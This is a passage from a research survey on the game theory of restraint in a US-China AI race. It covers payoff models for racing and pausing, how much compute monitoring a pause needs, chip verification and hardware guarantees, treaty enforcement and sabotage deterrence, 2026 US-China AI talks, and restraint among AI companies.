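They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They lower the payoff for a joint race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because domination is uncertain. They then say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true in the strict sense because a state now gets 3 either way if its rival holds back. But racing is still better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its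 rival would still race. Their conclusion therefore depends on other arguments, including that cooperation brings further benefits and that a state can influence whether its rival races.

Doubts that AI would let one state dominate others also weaken part of Katzke and Futerman's case. They expect a rival to consider a pre-emptive attack because it fears total defeat. If AI gives a more modest advantage, states have less reason to race but also less reason to fear that racing will start a war. States might then develop AI quickly for ordinary economic reasons, and would hold back only if they still thought AI might escape control.

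States could also try to shrink the winner's advantage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make itself more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets to AGI first. A state that could cope with losing would have less reason to race, though the paper doesn't propose this as a way to slow AI down.

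### Whose estimates count?

Nobody has measured any of these payoffs. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that there has been comparatively little rigorous study of how AGI affects competition between the United States and China. The models can show how bad a catastrophe would have to be for restraint to be in a state's interest, but not whether it would be that bad.

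States also act on the risk they perceive, whatever the actual risk. Roussel and colleagues think perceived risk is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, polls in which most Americans say they are worried, the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that worry has spread, but weak evidence that governments fear a catastrophe enough to give up a lead. Governments can set up an institute to test AI models without slowing AI development, and the US government's July 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

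Both states must also be worried enough. If two evenly matched states put *C* at 1 and 3, the less worried one will race whatever its rival does, so the more worried one does better to race too. Talking about the danger does little to solve this. In the model, a state is always better off if its rival pauses, so even a government that intends to race has reason to warn others about catastrophe.

Each side may also misjudge the other's plans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in July 2025 that no race to AGI had yet begun, and cited research that found no good evidence of one on China's side. They worry that a state could start a race by acting as if it were already in one. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a moratorium, pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But the company's aims may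 differ from the Chinese government's.

The models treat each state as a single decision-maker, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that politicians also play games of their own, such as trying to win the next election. A president who expects voters to punish slow growth this year may race even if the country would do better to wait. Leaders may also value the results differently from their citizens. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power at home as a drawback of winning, but the people who would hold that power might not see it as one. One reader of the philosophy teacher's essay suggested that a leader who expects to die of old age might accept some risk of catastrophe for the chance that superintelligence would find a cure for ageing.

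## How much monitoring would a mutual AI pause need, and for how long would it hold?

A state may want a joint pause and still gain by breaking it in secret. Its rival can deter this only if it can detect a breach early enough to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates how much monitoring this takes and how much two rivals would pay for it. He finds that a pause can stop being enforceable even if both sides have kept to it.

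His test is meant for pauses like the one in Plan A, a proposal in *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They stop advancing AI in 2035, when it reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and developers may train models only in audited data centres. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

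### What cheating is worth

Gan's example has two states, a leader and a follower. For each, surviving is worth 1 and strategic control is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one gets ahead unopposed. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do.

| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
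|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A state advances and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A state waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma rather than a trust dilemma. A state would cheat even if it were sure its rival would keep to the pause, because its payoff would be 3.2 instead of 2.5. Trust alone therefore can't sustain the pause.

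### Two tests

The two states first agree on a level of monitoring, *m*, and each pays 27*m* for it in advance. If one of them then cheats, *m* is the average number of findings per month that would reveal the cheating.

A breakout, a secret advance to win a lead, takes *w* months to succeed, a period called the response window. If the victim discovers the breakout in that time, it restarts its own programme and both states get 1.0. If not, the cheater gets 3.2. The threat to restart is credible because the victim gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by continuing to wait.

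The chance that no finding arrives within *w* months is $e^{-mw}$. A state does at least as well by complying when

$$2.5 \;\ge\; 3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1.0\,(1-e^{-mw}), \quad\text{so}\quad m \;\ge\; \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{3.2-1.0}{2.5-1.0} = \frac{0.383}{w}.$$

In general, the monitoring level must be at least ln((*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)) divided by the response window, where *C* is the payoff from cooperation, *T* the payoff from an unanswered breakout and *R* the payoff from a race.

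The states must also be willing to pay. Each can refuse the agreement and get 1.0 from racing, so it accepts only if

$$2.5 - 27m \ge 1.0, \quad\text{so}\quad m \le \frac{1.5}{27} = 0.056.$$

Some level of monitoring passes both tests as long as the response window is at least 6.89 months.

At the start of Gan's example the window is 12 months, so *m* must be at least 0.032. Monitoring this light would take 31 months on average to catch a cheater, with only a 32% chance of doing so within the window. It is still enough to deter cheating, because compared with complying, a successful breakout gains 0.7 and a discovered one loses 1.5.

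But a state that attempted a breakout would have a 68% chance of succeeding. A government that misjudged the odds, or wanted control more than its rival realised, might well try. Extra monitoring would make success less likely, but these states wouldn't buy much more of it. Even at the highest level they would pay for, they would have only a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time. Raising this to 90% would cost each state 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

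### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. At first the follower gets 81% of its progress from learning what the leader already knows, which closes about a tenth of the gap each month. As the gap narrows, there is less left to learn, and the follower has to rely more on its own slower research.

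During a joint pause, neither side's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same, but both sides keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that this doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that cheats later in the pause would therefore close the same gap faster.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
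|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18, pausing is still slightly better than racing, which has a payoff of 1.0. Support for the pause ends at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. Monitoring could still deter a breakout at month 24, but both states would rather race than pay for it.

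The leader's lead does not change during this time, so anyone who judged the pause by that lead would not see it becoming fragile. Greif and Laitin described institutions that become fragile in the same hidden way.

The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both tests can be met |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both states do matching safety research | 25.5 |
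| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

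Under matched safety research, the follower does as much safety work as the leader while both comply. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the remaining risk of catastrophe by about a third. He applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the example, which raises the payoff of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.4 months is enough.

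If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.4 months is enough. Support then lasts until month 31.8, where the calculation ends because a breakout begun any later could not succeed before the restart scheduled for month 36.

Closely matched rivals have less time to respond to cheating. A follower that is six months behind, but has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't need to learn from it, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so the pause could start only if monitoring were cheaper. If the two are also equally capable, a cheater takes the lead immediately, and the time to respond depends on how big a lead it needs to win.

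A larger gap between the rivals gives the leader longer to respond, but it may also improve the leader's chances in an open race. The follower then has less to gain from the pause and more reason to cheat. Gan considers these two effects separately and doesn't work out which is stronger.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he also chose the monitoring cost himself. The dates therefore illustrate a mechanism and are useless as forecasts. His example is a 36-month pause that starts when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research, while Plan A pauses for five years at a much higher level of AI capability. A longer pause wouldn't by itself change when support ends. In a version with slower AI progress and a 72-month pause, support still ended at month 19.1.

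The model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the final level of AI first, at month 39.6. Such a breakout is worth 3.2 to the follower only if it can do something decisive with its better AI while ahead. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

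Gan assumes a 12-month window for cheating by the leader. If that window also shrinks, and a lead of 12 months' progress is decisive, support ends at month 12.4.

The game covers a single review period. A state that starts to cheat can't stop, and nobody can punish it in later periods. Letting the states renew the pause repeatedly might make cooperation easier, as it does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Gan also leaves out the security risk of letting inspectors in, which Coe and Vaynman see as the main obstacle to arms control. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when both tests are met, so two states could agree to a pause, pay for the monitoring and still race because each expected the other to.

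The level of risk matters most of all. Gan took his timings from a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the danger is much greater than in his main example. There, racing from the start leads to catastrophe 80% of the time, and a 36-month pause with safety research cuts this to 2.3%. (These figures assume that the first state to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, even a 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%.)

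If a race carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race. With Gan's other values unchanged, restarting would recover control worth only 0.4 (a 20% chance of surviving, times a value of 2) and add 0.6 in development costs. The follower can foresee this, so no amount of monitoring will deter it from cheating. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. Until then, the states would need some other reason to comply. After that, the pause can enforce itself, but only until month 10.4.

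A lower risk doesn't make the pause last longer either. If full-speed development has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, the threat to restart is credible at once, but avoiding a race is worth less. At the original monitoring cost, support ends after 0.1 months, or about three days, and halving the cost extends it only to month 5.3. The 18.9 months in the main example therefore depends on governments fearing catastrophe enough to value a pause, but not so much that they would refuse to retaliate.

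### What inspectors can check now

Gan assumes states can buy as much detection as they are willing to pay for. Whether real inspectors could supply that much depends on the task. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into tracking new chips, checking what known chips are doing and finding hidden ones.

New chips are probably the easiest to track, because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates chip registries, site inspections and supply-chain controls as highly feasible for a treaty, because they resemble what the International Atomic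 Energy Agency already does with nuclear material.

Inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in declared data centres and installing security cameras, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). They would need permission to enter but no new technology. Most of the other methods the paper reviews would take years of research.

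Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing, because a data centre that serves customers may contain the same hardware as one that trains a forbidden model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check how chips are used, each of which they think could eventually work without the others. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. States could use these with little preparation, but nobody knows how often they would expose a government determined to hide something. The other three use security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between them, or sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all three until engineers make much more progress.

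In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They assume difficult technical and political conditions, so their estimate may be cautious. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a writer who contributed to the plan, says the monitoring technology would take one to two years. Either estimate would fit Plan A's timetable if the work started soon.

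The most detailed design comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft that invites readers to find its mistakes. It works in three steps:

1. Devices called network taps record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips. The owner keeps the recordings. The other side gets only hashes, which are short codes that reveal nothing about the data but would no longer match if anyone altered it.
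2. Later, the other side picks some jobs at random. The owner must feed the recordings of those jobs into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre.
3. These computers repeat the jobs and check that the results match. There are at least three of them, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and they must all agree before any answer leaves the room.

The design tries to reduce the conflict between transparency and security by keeping the models and the customers' data hidden from inspectors. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. In Gan's example, monitoring uses up 57% of the gain from the pause on the first day. If Cankaya's target is realistic, governments might find monitoring much easier to afford than Gan assumes.

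Random checks can catch a cheater very effectively. If the other side repeats one job in a thousand, chosen at random, a cheater that runs 383 forbidden jobs has a 32% chance of failing at least one check, which was enough to deter cheating at the start of Gan's example. With 5,000 forbidden jobs, the chance is over 99%.

| Method | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras at declared sites | Usable now | States must let inspectors in |
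| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Usable now | Unknown success rate |
| Satellite images | Usable now | May miss small sites |
| Slowing the data links between groups of chips, so that they can't train a model together | Proposal that needs minor changes to existing technology | Better ways of training across many sites could weaken it |
| Network taps with random re-runs | Companies sell taps, but nobody has proved the full system against a hostile state | Engineers still have to work out how to install and power the taps securely |
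| Chips that report their own use | Some chips have relevant security features | States may not trust the supplier |

False alarms could cause trouble even if the equipment works. In Gan's model every finding is true, but Cankaya points out that a failed check might result from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit of memory. If states treat every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if they accept faults as an excuse, cheaters will claim faults. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate a failed check.

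### The chips nobody declares

If monitoring inside declared data centres worked well, a cheater would do better to use chips its rival didn't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a way to record a data centre's traffic, leaves the problem of finding hidden chips outside its scope. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they gave less attention to this problem than to monitoring known sites.

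Scher and Thiergart cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which used public sources to locate the sites of 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 78% to the companies that owned them. Epoch looked only for large sites, and governments could do better with declarations and sales records. But satellites reliably find only data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might be able to train a large model together.

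The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. This is the planners' own figure, and nobody has tested it. Based on Epoch's total chip count, the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips.

This share matters because the follower in Gan's model breaks out with its full research programme, which speeds up as the country installs more chips. Suppose instead that the follower can use only a hidden stock of chips equal to 1.5% of the leader's computing power, and that inspectors keep new chips out of that stock. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, so the hidden project would still run at 12% of the leader's speed. By Gan's equations, the project would need about 16 months to close a six-month gap if it learned from the leader as easily as the model's follower does, and about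 41 months if it learned nothing from the leader. Both times are much longer than the 6.89 months the agreement requires, and neither would shrink during the pause, because the hidden stock wouldn't grow.

On these assumptions, strictly controlling new chips would prolong a pause more than frequently inspecting old ones, and protecting the leader's research secrets would also help. But Gan's model leaves out improvements in algorithms, which would let a hidden project do more with the same chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous AI needs less computing power, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once university-grade hardware is enough, states that don't trust each other could no longer make such a deal.

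## Which arrangements would make rivals prefer to stay in an AI agreement?

Monitoring deters a breach by making it harder to complete in secret. An agreement could also change what each side stands to gain or lose by paying the side that is behind, building the rules into the chips, excluding outsiders from the chip trade, or relying on threats of sabotage. Some of these arrangements could enforce themselves, but others depend on an enforcer that is easy to overlook.

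### Paying with knowledge

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a trade modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The laggard state stops trying to build "transformative AI", a breakthrough that would decide the race, and in return the leader shares some of its other discoveries.

In the model, each state can pay 1 per period to do research, which may produce a discovery but can also cause accidents that hurt both states. A discovery is worth more to a state if the other doesn't have it. Nobody knows how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI. The first state to reach it earns a reward in every later period, and the other incurs a penalty.

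Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard starts its own research, they race from then on.

In one of their examples, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery each period, and one in ten advances at the frontier leads to transformative AI. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each if both have it. Winning the race is worth 1 per period and losing it is worth −4. Each state's research causes accidents that reduce both states' payoffs by 0.25 per period on average, and the discount factor is 0.95. The table shows the results, with the gains rounded to whole numbers.

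| Gap (discoveries) | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Leader's gain from keeping the pact | Laggard's gain from keeping the pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 3 | −4 |
| 2 | 24% | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 17% | −1 | 6 |

The pact holds only when the laggard is two discoveries behind, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, and at a gap of three, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. The effect also depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a pact. If they are worth a great deal, no gap will make both sides cooperate.

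Higher stakes can help keep rivals in an agreement. If the penalty for losing the race is 1 per period instead of 4, the leader breaks the pact whatever the gap between the rivals, because it no longer fears losing enough to keep sharing.

The leader keeps sharing because each discovery it hands over preserves the laggard's ability to race. At a gap of two, withholding one discovery would save the leader 0.45 per period, or 9 in all, but it would start a race that the leader has a 17% chance of losing. If the leader paid in cash instead, the gap would grow until the laggard was too far behind to race, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing while it still had a chance. The leader, expecting this, would stop paying sooner, so the deal might never begin. A single large payment would be no better, because the laggard could take the money and race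 anyway. Cash can still work in some cases, such as when discoveries are so rare that the payments would last a long time.

Stafford and Trager also find that the pact can survive without perfect monitoring. A laggard that does research in secret still has to pay for the work, and an accident would expose it. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can share something on a fixed schedule. But a leader with a run of bad luck may then have nothing to share, and the pact will collapse even though nobody has cheated.

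This model has no external enforcer, but the pact ends when the leader reaches transformative AI, so the laggard accepts certain defeat. In the example, the laggard then loses 4 per period forever, and it agrees only because racing would be worse. A nuclear-armed laggard might have other choices, but the model leaves out war and sabotage. The pact also removes one racer without slowing the other, so it would do little for someone who thinks even a careful leader is likely to lose control of its AI.

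The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly supports the model. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading. Many countries without nuclear weapons, including several that American intelligence had thought capable of building them, objected to giving up the option for nothing. The superpowers then added promises to share civilian nuclear technology. But Dane Swango denies that the United States meant the treaty as a trade, and some studies find that countries that received civilian help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Stronger states also protected some members and imposed sanctions on some violators, so the treaty did not rely on self-enforcement alone.

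### Chips that keep the rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a trusted second processor to every advanced AI chip to check how the chip is used. The processor would sit between the chip and the outside world, and a tamper-proof case would enclose both. The processor could certify, for example, that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase the secret key it needs to sign such statements.

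*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two kinds of agreement that could use chips with these guarantees. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only provide evidence, and states decide how to respond to a breach. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden jobs, and no state can change the rules alone.

Their test of stability gives continued cooperation a value of 1. Winning a race is worth *V*, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability *q*, and the first state to defect wins an otherwise safe race with probability *w*, both states will stay in the agreement as long as

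$$V(1-q)\,w \le 1.$$

The table shows the highest value of *w* at which they stay.

| Value of winning (*V*) | 10% risk of catastrophe | 30% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% |

Evenly matched states that start racing at the same moment each have a 50% chance. If winning is worth 3, then, even instant detection will not save the agreement at either level of risk. If winning is worth only 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is above 33%, no head start is big enough to make defection pay. (In general this happens when *q* exceeds 1 − 1/*V*. Aarne and Petrie print 1/*V*, which does not follow from their own condition.)

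They acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat by a rival to destruction. This makes defection more tempting, because a defector that loses the race still has something left. If losing were worth 0.5, the 74% in the table would fall to 61%.

Aarne and Petrie conclude from the formula that a verification-based agreement is likely to be more stable than a ruleset-based one, even though it does less to prevent a breach. Under a verification-based agreement, a state that detects a breach can start racing at once, which keeps the cheater's advantage small. Under a ruleset-based agreement, a state might secretly find a way around the rules while they still restricted its rival's chips. The cheater could then build a lead in the time the rival needed to unlock its own chips.

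They see an exception if a breach lasting only a few hours could be decisive, since no response would come in time. Verification-based agreements can also collapse suddenly, because both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips that they could immediately put to forbidden uses. This gives both sides another reason to comply, but it also makes any failure worse.

All of this assumes that each side trusts the chips. Commercial designs are probably not secure enough, and a state may suspect that a rival's design contains a hidden back door. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could review an open design together or develop a new one. They could also put two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and make the device lock if their results differ. Or each bloc could make the protective cases for the other's chips, since it would have good reason to make them hard to open.

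Someone would still have to monitor the factories. If inspectors took apart one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch with 1,000 compromised devices. Random allocation would make it harder for a cheater to buy up the compromised batch. Older chips without the device would need separate monitoring.

A ruleset-based agreement also gives power to whoever approves the updates. Suppose each set of rules expires after three months and every major state must approve the next one. Any of them could then threaten to withhold approval and let everyone's chips lock. If a single state could extend the old rules instead, it might approve stricter rules for others and secretly keep its own chips on the old ones. The hardware would act as an external enforcer, but the states controlling it would face Hurwicz's problem of guarding the guardians. A verification-based agreement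 leaves punishment to its members, so it still has to be self-enforcing.

### A coalition against outsiders

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The halt could last for decades.

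The United States and China would lead the coalition and try to bring in everyone else. Only members could own large clusters of AI chips or buy the equipment to make them. Like the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol, this restriction would give outsiders a reason to join once enough others had. A country that stayed out and tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions first. If those failed, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

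For a small country, this is external enforcement by two superpowers. It could work well, but depends on the superpowers keeping their own agreement. The draft gives each of them a veto on the council that runs the treaty, so either could block a finding that it had broken the rules. Either could also block a search of its own territory, because the council must agree unanimously before inspectors can search a suspected site.

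The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China gather their own intelligence and by allowing any member to take protective action without the council's approval. But if one superpower cheats, the other still has to decide whether attacking it is worth the risk, and the long list of legal powers does not make the threat of attack more credible.

Leaving the treaty raises the same problem. To withdraw, a member must give 12 months' notice and surrender its AI chips or make them permanently unusable. A small state might comply to avoid an attack, but a superpower that wanted to race would have little reason to. Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each superpower permanently disable the other's AI chips.

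The draft agreement would be self-enforcing between the superpowers only if both thought superintelligence was dangerous enough to make staying in better than racing. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to reach this view once they understand the risks, and argue that a 10% chance of extinction should be enough. But they say the political will does not yet exist.

### Threatening to sabotage each other

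In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states may not need a treaty. If a state tries to build AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals can disable the project by hacking it or attacking its data centres. Any state considering such a project should expect this and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Katzke and Futerman expect similar attacks but treat them as a danger of racing rather than a source of stability.

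In Gan's model of a pause, a leader that catches a cheater prefers to keep waiting if a race is very likely to end in catastrophe, so its threat to race isn't credible. If the leader could disable the cheater's project through sabotage, it would have a way to respond without racing.

However, the threat has to be credible. Suppose a rival's success would harm a state by 10, and attacking the rival's project would harm the state by 3, including the risk of war. If the attack has a 60% chance of stopping a project that would otherwise succeed, it prevents an expected harm of 6, so the threat is credible. If the rival moves its computers underground and cuts that chance to 20%, the attack prevents an expected harm of only 2, which is less than the 3 it causes, so the threat is no longer credible.

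Timing is also a problem. If an attack has a 60% chance of stopping the project, the state should attack only when it thinks the project is at least 50% likely to succeed. A rival could keep making progress below that level. By the time the threat became credible, the state might have little time left to carry it out.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list what deterrence of this kind requires. States need clear red lines, a way to see when someone crosses them, and the ability and willingness to attack in response. Each project must be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the project. Only a narrow range of security levels meets both conditions, and a state can leave that range simply by improving its security.

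Barnett and Scher also doubt that leaders would carry out the more violent options. Destroying a data centre would be a dramatic step in relations between the United States and China, and most past sabotage took place in wartime. Exceptions include the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In both cases the target was Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

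Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that deterrence works only if the important players already believe in it. A government that has not understood the threat may cross a red line without expecting a response, and this could lead to war. They still don't reject deterrence, since an unrestrained race would also make war more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that states must recognise their situation, but say states can do so without long negotiations. Red lines for AI seem hard to settle that way, because rivals would have to agree on which training runs or capabilities cross them.

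A negotiated veto might serve the same purpose more safely. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would stop working if either bloc withheld its permission, and compare this to a less explosive form of MAIM. Withholding permission is easier than launching a missile and more likely to work, so the threat is more credible. But that ease also makes the veto tempting to use in an ordinary quarrel, and a state that planned to break the agreement would want to disable its rival's chips first.

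### What the United States and China have agreed

None of these arrangements was in place between the United States and China by early December 2026. The two governments had discussed AI guardrails in May but signed nothing, and the AI chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not being shipped, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

The United States and China made more progress in September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the leaders also agreed to set up a channel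 for AI safety incidents and to call the technology "super intelligence".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but did not define superintelligence, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

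The incident channel could be useful even though it punishes nobody, because it lets each side ask about a suspicious event before responding and explain which actions it would treat as a threat. That would help two states that both want restraint but doubt each other, though it would not restrain a state that expected to gain by cheating.

The understanding on military AI may hold simply because commanders want to control their own weapons. If so, it is self-enforcing but shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense, because it requires little that the two sides would not do anyway. It would be harder to sustain if weapons that act without waiting for a human started winning battles, because each side would be tempted to remove the human and the other would struggle to notice. Even a chip with built-in guarantees would have trouble detecting whether it was flying a drone, according to Aarne and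 Petrie. Faisal (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* that Bessent presented the understanding as separate from the two countries' competition over AI.

American policy on chips probably affects incentives more than any of these statements. The United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. If the limits slow the growth of China's computing power, Gan's model implies that the United States would have longer to respond to a Chinese breakout. In Stafford and Trager's model, though, a leader that pulls too far ahead has less reason to keep a bargain. Chip sales could serve as an incentive, much like shared knowledge, because they would help China keep up, but neither government has announced a deal that ties chip sales to restraint in AI.

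Scher and colleagues sketch six stages for reaching their treaty. The first includes joint declarations by heads of state, and the second includes secure channels between officials, so the 2026 understandings cover parts of both. In the second stage, each side would also list its data centres every year and give notice of large training runs. Those steps would give each government something specific to check, but neither has agreed to them yet.

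## Can rival AI companies hold one another to restraint?

AI companies could slow down without waiting for a treaty. Only a few build the most advanced models, and in September 2026 the leaders of four of them publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. But each company would still profit by going faster than the rest.

Suppose any one of five companies can win business worth 3 from its rivals by skipping a safety measure. Skipping it also adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost every company 100. The company expects to lose 1 from the extra risk, so it comes out 2 ahead. If all five skip the measure, none wins business from the others and each is 5 worse off. But a company that held back alone would be 7 worse off, so all five skip it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and these figures leave out the harm to everyone outside the industry.

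Investors add to the pressure. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, listed profit among the obstacles to a slowdown and noted that Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, and OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT, were both heading for very large share offerings. OpenAI postponed its offering, citing safety work. Anthropic went public in November.

Fear of a disaster can become a reason to race. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, imagined a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds powerful AI itself and 60% if a rival does. Such a company would like everybody to slow down but won't stop alone. Two rivals can each believe that a good outcome is more likely if they build it themselves.

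### What can a company do to a rival that cheats?

Reputation restrains people only if others can see a breach and are able and willing to punish it. Everyone can see a model once a company releases it, but companies train models in private and can use a new one in their own research before selling it.

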